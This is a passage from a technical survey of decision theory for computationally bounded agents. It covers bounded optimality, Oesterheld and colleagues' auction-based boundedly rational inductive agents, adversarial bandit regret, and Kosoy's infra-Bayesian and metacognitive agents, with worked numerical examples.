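The theorem about AIXItl proves that, in every situation, its estimate of future reward is at least as high as that of any admitted program. It does not prove that AIXItl earns at least as much reward. A program might play excellent chess without being able to justify a high estimate, and AIXItl would ignore it. Switching between programs can also ruin a plan, because the new program may be unable to continue a chess attack that the previous one began. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says the construction seems to have moved the problem of AI "just to a different level", but describes the reduction to purely computational questions as progress.

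### Who finds the best program?

Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't identify it. Oesterheld and colleagues object that it moves the decision problem from the agent to the agent's designer. For example, suppose an agent will choose only once between a payoff equal to the 10^100-th binary digit of pi and a sure payoff of 0.6. "Take the digit" and "take the 0.6" are both tiny programs that run instantly, so the machine's limits rule out neither. The first is bounded optimal if the digit is 1, and the second is if the digit is 0. A designer who wants the best program therefore has to know the digit.

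The designer could instead average over two environments, one for each value of the digit. With equal weights, the program that takes the 0.6 has the highest average score. But these weights are probabilities for a mathematical fact that is already fixed, and the definition of bounded optimality doesn't specify how to choose them. Logical induction and the other probabilistic theories are meant to supply such probabilities.

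Over a long series of such choices, the answer depends less on any one digit. An 8-megabyte program can store at most about 67 million binary digits, so if the questions come at random from a much larger range, stored answers rarely help and the program needs a general method. If no program on the machine can predict the digits better than chance, and about half of them are ones, the best policy is nearly always to take the 0.6. But the designer would need to know that the machine cannot predict the digits, and nobody has proved this.

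The mail sorter's designer also needs to know the running time and quality of each rule and how likely each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian show that a designer can learn some of this from examples. If every learned rule is within 0.02 of the best rule with the same running time, and every estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the resulting program is at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 worse than the optimum. This learning happens before the agent starts work, and the result assumes that the letters it later sorts resemble the examples.

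Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, prove that no computable agent learns to act optimally in every computable environment, even on average in the long run, so a designer must make some assumptions about the environment. For any program that chooses between two actions, there is an environment that runs a copy of the program and rewards only the action it does not choose. The program earns 0 in every round, while always choosing the other action would earn 1 in every round. If the designer assigns probabilities to the environments, there is a best program for the machine, but it must still do badly in some of them.

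Settling for a good program instead of the best does not remove the need for knowledge either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that inspects options at random and accepts or rejects each one by a test that depends on its utility. The search effort depends on how common good options are, not on how many options there are. Hardly any of the 2^(2^26) programs that fit into 8 megabytes play legal chess, so random search would take too long unless the designer knew roughly where to look.

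Universal search requires much less knowledge from the designer because it does the designer's work itself, but its running time includes enormous constants. The mail sorter's designer, by contrast, knows a great deal and does about a million steps of work once to produce a program that can sort letters for years. Moving the problem to the designer helps in such cases because the designer has more time than the agent, and the same work serves many decisions.

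The gain disappears when the designer is as limited as the agent, because choosing how to search for programs also takes effort, and the regress starts again. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar objection to a definition of intelligence in which a super-intelligent designer selects the agent from outside the world, where no real agent can be. Russell and Subramanian's definition also holds the machine fixed, but an agent may be able to change its own machine. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that thinking can modify some of the limits on thinking, so an agent would have to optimise these as well.

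Oesterheld and colleagues add that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent, for example if the environment contains a prediction of the designer's choice. They conclude that no theory can specify how best to spend, for instance, ten hours of computing time on any given problem. Their own learning agent needs no optimisation in advance, but its guarantees hold only in the limit.

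## How can an agent learn which calculations to trust without probabilities for statements?

The agent that Oesterheld and colleagues propose looks for good programs while making decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never finds out what reward the other options would have given, and the theory does not assume that there is any fact about this.

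In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that recommends one option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The program can use any calculation to choose the option. Suppose the agent can bet that a large number is prime. One hypothesis might run a quick test and, when the number passes, recommend the bet and promise a reward of 0.95. Another might always recommend declining. The agent doesn't need to assign a probability to "this number is prime" or understand the test. It follows a hypothesis's recommendations in some rounds and compares the rewards it receives with those promised.

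In each round, the agent also states an estimate of its reward. Its designer chooses the class of hypotheses it must take seriously, such as all programs that fit into 8 megabytes or all that run within some time limit.

### Two conditions on promises and estimates

The first condition is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average. Let e₁, e₂, … be its estimates and r₁, r₂, … its rewards. For every ε > 0 there must be a round after which

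[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T ≤ ε.

The condition is one-sided, so the agent may keep earning more than it expects. By itself, the condition does not restrict the agent's choices. An agent that always bets on a digit of pi and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 satisfies the condition if half the digits are ones.

The other condition, coverage, constrains the choices. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It tests a hypothesis by taking the option that the hypothesis recommends and noting the result. The record of the hypothesis is the sum, over all its tests so far, of

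reward received − reward promised.

An agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if the record in the rounds where it rejects the hypothesis tends to negative infinity. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) is an agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the class.

Suppose a hypothesis always promises a reward of 0.8, its recommendations yield 0.6 on average, and the agent expects 0.7. After 100 tests, the hypothesis's record is about −20. The agent still can't stop testing, because it must keep testing the hypothesis as long as it keeps rejecting it, though the tests may become very rare. A hypothesis that promises less than the agent expects needs no tests.

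Coverage deals with the choice between 5 and 10 dollars, in which an agent with a logical inductor could take the 5 forever. With the rewards scaled to 0.5 and 1, an agent that always takes the 5 and expects 0.5 rejects the hypothesis "take the 10, promise 1" in every round. But every test of this hypothesis would pay exactly 1, so its record could never fall below zero, and the agent is not a BRIA. A high enough promise thus forces the agent to try an option it has been avoiding.

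### An auction for the right to decide

One way to build a BRIA is to hold an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the lower of its promise and its current wealth. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, whether or not it wins. In the main example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so each hypothesis eventually receives enough for another test. The allowances for round n total about 1.64/n, which shrinks towards zero.

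Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a known payoff of 0.4 and a payoff equal to the binary digit of pi at position 2^t after the point. A bold hypothesis, first on the list, recommends the digit and promises 0.9. A safe hypothesis, second on the list, recommends the known payoff and promises 0.4. The digits at positions 2, 4 and 8 are all 0.

| Round | Bold bid | Safe bid | Agent takes | Reward | Bold wealth afterwards | Safe wealth afterwards |
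|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | the digit (tie) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.25 | the digit | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.38 | the digit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.40 | the 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

In round 2, for example, the bold hypothesis pays 0.9, gets nothing back and receives an allowance of 1/2, which leaves 1 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.6. By round 4 it can no longer outbid the safe hypothesis. The digit at position 16 is a 1, but the agent has taken the 0.4 and gains nothing from that digit. By round 5 the bold hypothesis has saved enough to outbid the safe hypothesis again, but the digit is another 0 and it loses 0.58.

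The same bookkeeping proves that the agent does not overestimate on average in the long run. Money enters the system only as allowances and rewards, and it leaves only as winning bids, which are the agent's estimates. Over the four rounds, the estimates add up to 1.9 and the rewards to 0.4, an overestimate of 1.5. This equals the roughly 2.6 the two hypotheses received in allowances minus the 1.1 they still hold. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so wealth is never negative and the total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowances. After a million rounds, the allowances total about 24, so the average overestimate is at most about 0.000024 per round.

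Coverage follows from the growth of the allowances. Suppose the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often but tests it only finitely often. After the last test, the hypothesis's wealth only grows, so it eventually exceeds 1, after which the hypothesis can always bid its full promise. Because the agent's estimate is the highest bid, the promise can then no longer exceed the estimate, which contradicts the assumption that the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis. So the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often. Whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis, the hypothesis's wealth is below its promise and so below 1. Since its total allowance eventually becomes very large, it must have lost nearly all of that allowance in tests, so its record tends to minus infinity.

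### Why the choices settle on the better side of one half

Now suppose the known payoff is 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds. Always taking it earns 0.5 on average, and so does always taking the digit, if half the digits are ones. An agent that takes the digit in odd rounds and the known payoff in even rounds averages (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6.

The safe hypothesis recommends the known payoff and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero however many times it is tested, so a BRIA can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds. An agent that takes the known payoff every time can still satisfy this bound.

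A hypothesis that always recommends the digit and promises 0.49 rules that out. If nobody with the agent's computing power can predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average however the agent selects them. The hypothesis's record then grows by about 0.01 per test instead of falling, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often too. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate is therefore at least the larger of 1/2 and the known payoff, apart from an error that tends to zero.

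Since a BRIA does not overestimate, it must also earn this much, which is 0.6 on average. An agent that cannot predict the digits can average 0.6 only by taking the digit when the known payoff is 0.3 and the known payoff when it is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. If the known payoffs approached 1/2, mistakes would barely reduce the agent's earnings, and it might keep making them.

### The adversarial offer without a contradiction

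In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a deterministic agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and a gamble that pays 0 if the agent picks it and would have paid 1 otherwise. That payoff of 1 led an omniscient agent into contradiction, but a BRIA never receives it, and the two conditions for being a BRIA don't refer to it.

Under the hypothesis "take the sure option, promise 1/2", the reward always equals the promise. The agent's estimate must therefore be at least 1/2 from some round on, and its average reward must reach 1/2 in the limit. If it took the gamble in a tenth of all rounds, it would average only 0.45, so the frequency with which it takes the sure option must tend to 1. The agent that relied on a logical inductor's probabilities earned an average of 0.25.

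The auction also limits how often the agent repeats the mistake. Once a hypothesis that recommends the sure option has enough money to bid 1/2, it can keep bidding that amount, because it gets back what it pays. From then on, a hypothesis that recommends the gamble must pay at least 1/2 to win, and it gets nothing back. The allowances total 24 over the first million rounds, which is enough for fewer than 50 such gambles.

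### How much computation the agent needs

In their first theorem, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can compute a BRIA in only slightly more time than the hypotheses use. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent runs in time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q grows without limit but can grow almost as slowly as the designer likes. The list of hypotheses may be infinite, so the program cannot run them all at once. It gives hypothesis i no allowance until after round i, and a hypothesis without wealth cannot bid above zero. In each round, the program therefore needs to run only finitely many hypotheses, compare their bids and update their wealth.

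The extra time is unavoidable, according to their second theorem. If an agent ran within the same time limit as its hypotheses, one of them could run a copy of the agent, recommend an option that the agent does not pick, and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis whenever it had at least two options and an estimate below 1. But the agent could never test the hypothesis, since it never takes the recommended option. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, the agent does not cover the hypothesis and so is not a BRIA.

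"Slightly more time" describes only how the running time grows. To cover all programs of up to 20 bits, the agent eventually has to run about two million programs in every round.

The number of rounds is a greater obstacle. Suppose the agent expects 0.5, and the tenth hypothesis on the list identifies a method that earns 0.8. That hypothesis needs wealth above 0.5 to win even one auction. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n, the tenth has received a total of about (ln n + 0.58)/100 by then, which reaches 0.5 only after about 3 × 10^21 rounds.

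A different allowance can speed this up. The proof works for any allowance that gives each hypothesis an unlimited total and whose sum over all hypotheses, averaged over rounds, tends to zero. With 1/(√n × i²), the tenth hypothesis could win an auction after about 660 rounds, but the bound on overestimation is weaker. After a million rounds it is 0.0033 per round instead of 0.000024. A designer can thus trade accuracy for speed, but the theorems hold only in the limit and don't establish when the agent will start to perform well.

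### Guaranteed payoffs and unpredictable ones

The third theorem generalises the argument about the safe hypothesis. Suppose that in every round t, some option gives a reward of at least L_t if the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can find this option and calculate L_t. Then, in the limit, the average reward of a BRIA is at least the average of the L_t.

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends the option in question and promises L_t. Whenever the agent tests it, the reward is at least L_t, so the record never falls and cannot tend to minus infinity. The agent can therefore cover the hypothesis only by rejecting it finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is at least L_t in every round. The result follows because the agent's average reward cannot fall below its average estimate in the limit. If the agent rejected the hypothesis in 1,000 early rounds,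 its estimates fell short of L_t by at most 1,000 in total, or 0.001 per round after a million rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the theorem as protection against schemes that extract money. If the agent can always guarantee itself a certain amount, it cannot keep ending up with less. The agent may still lose any finite amount first, as with a logical inductor's protection against Dutch books.

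The fourth theorem concerns average payoffs instead of guaranteed ones. If the payoffs of an option are pseudorandom with means μ₁, μ₂, … that an efficient program can calculate, a BRIA earns at least the average of these means in the limit. The proof uses hypotheses that promise slightly less than the mean, like the modest hypothesis about the digits of pi. The agent itself decides when to test these hypotheses, so the payoffs must be unpredictable for a program with the agent's computing time, which is a little more than the hypotheses have. Otherwise the agent could unfairly discredit the hypothesis about pi by testing it only on digits that it knew to be 0.

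The same result holds, with probability 1, for truly random payoffs. When every option is a lottery whose average payoff is easy to calculate, a BRIA eventually chooses the lottery with the highest average nearly every time. It then behaves like an agent that maximises expected utility, although its definition does not mention expected utility.

### Why the hypotheses have to make promises

An agent that tries out various policies and follows whichever has earned the most on average can end up preferring a worse policy, because it may test the policies in different rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues explain this problem. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. In half the rounds it can choose between 0.3 and 0.4, and in the others between 0.6 and 0.9. The policy "take the largest" earns 0.65 on average. A second policy, which takes the smallest number above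 1/2 if there is one and the largest number otherwise, earns 0.5. But if the agent happens to test "take the largest" only in the low-value rounds and the second policy only in the high-value ones, it sees average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6 and prefers the second policy.

Promises let an agent compare hypotheses fairly even when some rounds offer more reward than others. A hypothesis that takes the largest number can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones, and it keeps its promise whenever the agent tests it. An agent could also choose its test rounds at random, as in a clinical trial, but it would need a source of randomness that is independent of the environment. For any fixed schedule of tests, some environment makes the comparison unfair.

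### Predictors that foresee the test

In a version of Newcomb's problem with small prizes, a closed box contains 0.9 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box always contains 0.1. If the predictor is always right, taking only the closed box pays 0.9 and taking both pays 0.1. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that a BRIA learns to take only the closed box. Evidential decision theory recommends the same choice. Oesterheld (2018) had already argued that an agent that repeats what has worked well will follow that theory, in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*.

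Value-based reinforcement learners, which learn a value for each action from experience, behave differently. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy picks is best given that the agent has that policy. Taking only the closed box is not ratifiable, because the box is full for an agent with that policy, so taking both would give a reward of 1.

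A BRIA avoids this result only because the predictor foresees its tests. When the agent tests the hypothesis "take both, promise 1", the predictor has left the closed box empty, so the promise fails. Suppose instead that the predictor knows only how often the agent has taken the closed box alone so far, and puts 0.9 times this frequency into the box. Taking both boxes then pays 0.1 more in every round, and a hypothesis can promise exactly what taking both pays and keep its promise. A BRIA has to match it, so it learns to take both boxes and eventually earns about 0.1 per round. Garrabrant's exploring agent lost its bonus of 100 dollars in much the same way.

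### Two such agents in a game

Two BRIAs playing each other can reach a wide range of outcomes. In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. A player can secure at least 0.25 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in their fifth theorem that each BRIA earns at least this secure amount in the limit. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their secure amounts, some pair of BRIAs comes arbitrarily close to it.

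Steady cooperation is one such pattern. The proof constructs two agents that always expect 0.7 and cooperate in, say, 98 percent of rounds. They earn at least 0.98 × 0.75 = 0.735 on average, so they do not overestimate. They test ambitious hypotheses only in the remaining rounds, when one player tries out an action while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 then gets 0.25, so its record falls by 0.65 each time, and the agent has good reason to reject it.

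This differs from the usual explanation of cooperation in repeated games, which is that players fear later punishment for defecting. A BRIA aims only at the reward in the current round, and it cooperates because defecting has never brought it more reward when it tried.

Oesterheld and colleagues find the theorem attractive because methods based on regret necessarily end in mutual defection here. But the proof relies on an unusual arrangement in which both agents know which rounds are for testing and the hypotheses cannot predict them. If the hypotheses could predict the test rounds, they could make high promises only in the other rounds. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two agents built separately, each with its own auction, would start to cooperate.

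The theorem also permits much less attractive patterns. Suppose one player always cooperates, while the other defects in 60 percent of rounds and cooperates in the rest. The exploited player earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 per round on average, and the other earns 0.9. Since 0.3 is more than 0.25, two BRIAs can also settle on this pattern. It is an open question whether the frequencies of play converge to a standard game-theoretic equilibrium.

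### Adversarial bandits and the problem with regret

The closest established theory concerns adversarial bandits. A gambler repeatedly chooses one of K slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the payoff of the arm he pulls. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) assume nothing about how the payoffs arise, except that they lie within a known range. Like Oesterheld and colleagues, they measure the gambler against a class of advisers, which they call experts. An expert recommends arms, or probabilities for arms, without promising any payoff.

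The algorithm Exp4 gives each expert a weight, takes the weighted average of their recommendations, and uses it to draw an arm at random, with a small chance of drawing any arm. It estimates the arm's reward by dividing the reward received by the probability of drawing that arm. If an arm has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5, the algorithm records 5 when it draws the arm and 0 when it does not, which averages to the correct 0.5. An expert's weight grows exponentially with the total estimated reward of its recommendations.

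For two arms, 1,000 experts and a million rounds, the bound of Auer and colleagues implies an expected regret of less than 9,800 against the best expert, or under 0.01 per round. The theory of BRIAs has no comparable bound. The bound of Auer and colleagues holds after any finite number of rounds and depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm.

Defining regret requires knowing the payoffs the other arms would have given. The bound also requires that the adversary setting the payoffs cannot foresee the current random draw, though it may know the algorithm and all past draws. *FPL Analysis for Adaptive Bandits* notes that a learner must in general randomise to protect itself from an adversary that knows its algorithm.

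The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows what happens without private randomness. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round tends to zero. Suppose a deterministic agent takes the sure option in a share s of rounds, and count the gamble as worth 1 in exactly those rounds. The agent earns s/2 on average. Always taking the sure option would have earned 1/2, and always taking the gamble would have earned s. The average regret against the better of these two policies is therefore

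max(1/2, s) − s/2,

which is never less than 1/4. No deterministic agent can have sublinear regret here, even against only two rivals.

The agent with the lowest regret earns much less than the best agent. Regret is lowest, at 1/4, when s = 1/2, where the agent earns 1/4 per round. A BRIA approaches s = 1, where it earns 1/2 per round but has a regret of 1/2. An agent with private random numbers can avoid this conflict between low regret and high reward. If it takes each option with probability 1/2, and the prediction comes from a separate run with other random numbers, the gamble also pays 1/2 on average, so neither fixed policy would have done better.

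Oesterheld and colleagues still choose not to require private randomness, partly because an agent can have low regret and still get low reward. In one of their examples, both options are worth 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent picks the first. Every agent has zero regret because the options are always worth the same, even though an agent that always picks the first gets 3/4 and one that never picks it gets 1/4.

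Bandit researchers have noticed the same weakness. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that ordinary regret is inadequate when the adversary reacts to the player's actions. They propose policy regret, which compares the player's earnings with what another policy would have earned if the adversary had reacted to that policy instead. An agent that always takes the sure option in the adversarial offer has no policy regret, since an agent that always gambled would have earned nothing.

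But Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. For example, suppose a player first chooses between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 in every later round and the other to 0 forever. The player can't tell in advance which is which, and picking the wrong one means missing nearly 1 per round on average. For adversaries with limited memory, Arora and colleagues give a general method that turns an algorithm with sublinear ordinary regret into one with sublinear policy regret.

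A BRIA does not solve the problem of the two doors either. If it picks the wrong one, every later promise of a positive reward fails, and the agent learns to expect no reward while still meeting both conditions. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs does not help, because it applies only when some option gives a high reward in every round, whatever the agent did before.

### Plans longer than one step

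In the two-door problem, the agent needs to value a choice for its effect on later rounds, which the criterion does not require. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* examines problems with extending the auction to plans of several steps. If hypotheses bid for single actions, an outsider can ruin a plan by outbidding its owner at one essential step. The obvious remedy is to sell a whole sequence of actions, together with the reward at the end, for a single payment, but then one must decide whether the owner has to sell the plan if someone later offers more.

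If the owner can refuse to sell, a hypothesis that starts out rich can buy long stretches of the future and use the steady income to keep all others out. If the owner has to sell, a scavenger, or "hyena", can exploit it. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss the next day, and then to a reward of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis should be willing to pay up to 10 for it. The hyena waits for the coin toss, then offers slightly more than the owner paid if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails.

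The owner now gets back only its price b after heads, and 5 after tails. It breaks even if

(b + 5)/2 = b,

so it cannot afford to pay more than 5. An alternative with a certain reward of 6 would then win the auction, although the risky action is worth 10.

The owner could protect itself by basing its selling price on the coin, for instance by asking for 15 after heads. It would then have to track every event that might affect its plan's value, instead of only the plan's average value. A separate prediction market could supply this information to all the hypotheses. But if this market is tied too closely to the auction, the original problem may return, because bets about actions that nobody takes are never settled.

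If the prediction market were a logical inductor, it would also supply the coherence among beliefs that the theory lacks. A BRIA estimates only the reward from its current decision. If it is offered one bet on each of two mutually exclusive claims, it may estimate a reward of 0.7 for each bet without violating either condition. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could make such estimates coherent. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor that makes some of its choices pseudorandomly.

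## What does an agent gain by choosing which programs to run?

The auction in a BRIA decides which hypothesis's advice the agent follows, but not which calculations are worth doing. In every round the agent runs each hypothesis that has money to bid, whether or not its calculation is likely to help. Kosoy has proposed an agent that chooses which calculations to run. She first called the idea Turing reinforcement learning, because it connects an agent that learns from rewards to a general-purpose computer, and now calls it a metacognitive agent. The agent acts in the world, but can also submit programs to the computer and learn from their outputs.

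The design combines the two families. The agent holds beliefs about computations, as a logical inductor does, but Kosoy judges it by the reward it earns in the world. Most of the design is still a research proposal. The proved results, many of them regret bounds, are about simpler agents that do not choose programs.

### Regret bounds and traps

For an environment E and N rounds, an agent's regret is

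regret(E, N) = (expected total reward of the best policy for E) − (expected total reward of the agent).

A regret bound is a limit B(N) that holds for every environment in some class. It is useful if B(N)/N tends to zero, because the agent then earns nearly as much per round, in the long run, as if it had known the environment from the start.

The standard example is a row of K slot machines, each with fixed odds that the agent does not know. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes the usual algorithm for it. The algorithm adds a bonus to each machine's average payoff so far and plays the machine with the highest total. The bonus is large for machines that the agent has rarely tried. If the optimistic figure is right, the agent has found a good machine, and if it is wrong, the agent soon learns this. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most

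8 × √(K × N × ln N) + 3K.

With 10 machines and a million rounds, this is about 94,000, or 0.094 per round.

No useful bound exists if the class contains traps, irreversible mistakes from which no later learning can recover. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats a choice like the one between the two doors as a pair of environments. In environment 1, action A leads to the good state, worth 1 per round, and action B to the bad one, worth 0. In environment 2, the results are reversed. Let q be the probability that the agent starts with A. The agent has not observed anything yet, so q is the same in both environments, and

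regret(1, N) = (1 − q) × N,  regret(2, N) = q × N.

These add up to N, so at least one of them is N/2 or more. Whatever the agent does and however long it lives, it loses half a unit per round in one of the environments.

Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. Kosoy objects that the real world is not like this, since a person who jumps off a cliff cannot go back. Other agents add more traps because they have memories, so a trading partner who has been cheated once may never trade again.

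Even without traps, an agent may learn slowly. Kosoy describes a game in which the agent types a password one bit at a time, gets a reward if it is right, and starts again if it is wrong. No mistake is permanent, and the game's description is little longer than the password. But a 40-bit password has about a trillion possible values, and the agent can only guess. A regret bound that covers such games must therefore grow rapidly with the length of the environment's description. Kosoy suggests treating such a password as bad luck instead of something the agent should have learned, but has not proved a regret bound that does this.

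One can also drop regret as the criterion and look for the policy with the highest average reward, weighted by the agent's initial probabilities for the environments. Such a policy exists even if there are traps. If the agent gives environment 1 a probability of 0.7, for example, it should choose A. But in more complicated cases even approximating this policy is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method would also solve a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. This is true even if there are only a few simple hypotheses and none of them involve randomness. Traps therefore also cause a computational problem, which metacognitive agents might help with.

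### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

A bounded agent can plan only with hypotheses that it has the resources to compute with. The world contains far more computation than the agent can perform, including other agents that may be just as complex. If Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. The true environment is therefore usually missing from the agent's hypotheses, which makes the learning problem nonrealizable.

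A regret bound for the hypotheses may then be worthless in the actual world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two actions, where the first incurs a loss of 1 per round and the second incurs none. The agent also sees a bit in each round. Under all its hypotheses, the bits are independent draws whose odds depend at most on the current action. One possible policy is "take the first action as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, then take the second action forever". Under every hypothesis the pattern breaks after fewer than three rounds on average, so the policy has very little regret. But in a world where the bits always alternate, the policy takes the first action forever and incurs a loss of 1 in every round.

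Adding a hypothesis for alternating bits fixes this case, but the same can happen with any pattern that the hypotheses leave out. For example, the bit might be 1 in round n exactly when n is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1). No machine with a fixed, finite memory can produce this sequence, so an agent whose hypotheses are all such machines may have a policy that fails on it.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

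In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as a theory developed to solve the problem of nonrealizability. An ordinary hypothesis assigns one probability distribution over outcomes to each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M assigns a whole set of distributions, M(a), to each action a, and does not assign probabilities to the members of the set. The agent values an action by its lowest expected reward over the set:

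value of a = lowest expected reward under any distribution in M(a).

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two slot machines that pay either 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities may change in every round. The worst-case expected payoffs are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent picks the second machine.

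Infra-Bayesianism also changes the definition of regret. It compares the agent's reward with the highest value of any action, which is 0.4 per round in this example. If the first machine pays 0.7 on average and the second 0.4, an agent that always picks the second has no regret by this definition, although it could have earned 0.3 more per round. This standard is weaker than the usual one, but it applies in every environment that stays within the sets, even if the agent has no hypothesis that describes the environment exactly.

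The Simplified Adversarial Offer, where ordinary regret favoured a bad policy, causes no difficulty here. One true hypothesis is that the sure option gives a reward of 1/2 and the gamble gives a reward between 0 and 1. The highest guaranteed reward is 1/2, so an agent that always takes the sure option has no regret against this hypothesis.

Partial hypotheses also help with the square-free sequence. Suppose the agent incurs a loss of 1 whenever the bit is 1, in addition to any loss from its action. Consider the hypothesis that the bit is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and can be anything in the others. In the worst case, all the other bits are 1. They make up 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 of the rounds, so an agent that always takes the action with no loss has an average loss of at most 0.667 per round. An agent with low regret against this hypothesis must keep its average loss down to about this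 level in every environment that fits the hypothesis, including the square-free one. There the 1s alone add an average loss of 6/π² ≈ 0.608 per round, so in the long run the agent can take the other action in at most about 6 percent of rounds. It doesn't need to work out which of the remaining numbers are square-free. If the hypothesis also covers multiples of 25, the limit falls to about 3 percent.

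The same calculation shows that the guarantee is only as good as the agent's best true hypothesis. If the agent's only hypothesis is "any bit can be 1", the guarantee only limits its loss to 1 per round. The agent can then take the higher-loss action in 39 percent of rounds without regret, because its losses in the other rounds are far enough below 1 to make up for the mistakes.

An agent can still learn when its hypotheses are sets. Kosoy proved this for any class of such hypotheses with finitely many states, provided that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever happens within the sets. Learning here means that the average regret per round tends to zero against every hypothesis in the class. Requiring every state to stay reachable excludes traps, so infra-Bayesianism does not make the two-door problem any easier.

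### An agent with a computer

Computations are an extreme case of nonrealizability. No program can determine the output of every other program, or even whether each one stops, so no hypothesis the agent can compute is right about all of them. But a partial hypothesis can be right, such as the hypothesis that two particular programs always give the same output, which doesn't specify what that output is or how any other program behaves.

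A metacognitive agent uses such hypotheses in a repeated cycle:

1. It receives an observation from the world.
2. It chooses a program and submits it to the computer.
3. It observes the output, or the fact that the program has not finished in the time allowed.
4. It revises its beliefs about this program and related ones, and about any part of the world that depends on them.
5. It runs another program or acts in the world, and an action may bring a reward.

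The choice between a digit of pi and a sure 0.6 shows what the agent can gain. Suppose the digit is close enough to compute, but the calculation delays the agent and costs it 0.1. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, calculating first is worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7,

which is more than 0.6. The calculation is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 0.2. A logical inductor, whose theorems arrive in a fixed order, never weighs a calculation against its cost in this way.

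Kosoy suggests expressing the agent's beliefs about the world in terms of programs. "The world behaves as program P does" can be a short hypothesis even if P takes years to run. If the world is computable, some hypothesis of this form describes it exactly. The agent's remaining uncertainty is then about what P and other programs output, which it can reduce by running programs.

Choosing which programs to run is also supposed to help the agent cope with traps. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can make mistakes in its computations that would be too dangerous to make in the world. Suppose it believes that action A leads to the good state if a certain program outputs 0, and that action B does otherwise. It can run the program before it acts. If the right action depends on something that no calculation reveals, the agent still has to guess, and its regret is still at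 least N/2 in one of the environments. Metacognition can help an agent find the best plan according to its own beliefs, but it does not restore the missing regret bound.

In a later sketch, Kosoy considers an agent that can quickly calculate the probability of each possible next observation but cannot quickly find the best plan. Similarly, a chess player can easily see the result of each move from the rules but has trouble finding the best move. The agent treats its own predictions as the output of a program, runs this program on many imagined histories, and looks for regularities that make planning easier. Kosoy thinks an efficient learning method probably exists for suitable classes of regularities, but the sketch contains no proof.

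The agent might also be able to improve its own learning. Its hypotheses may include facts about the programs it uses to learn, so it could discover a shortcut and start using it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says only that the agent can "arguably" do this.

### A short, slow program and a long, fast one

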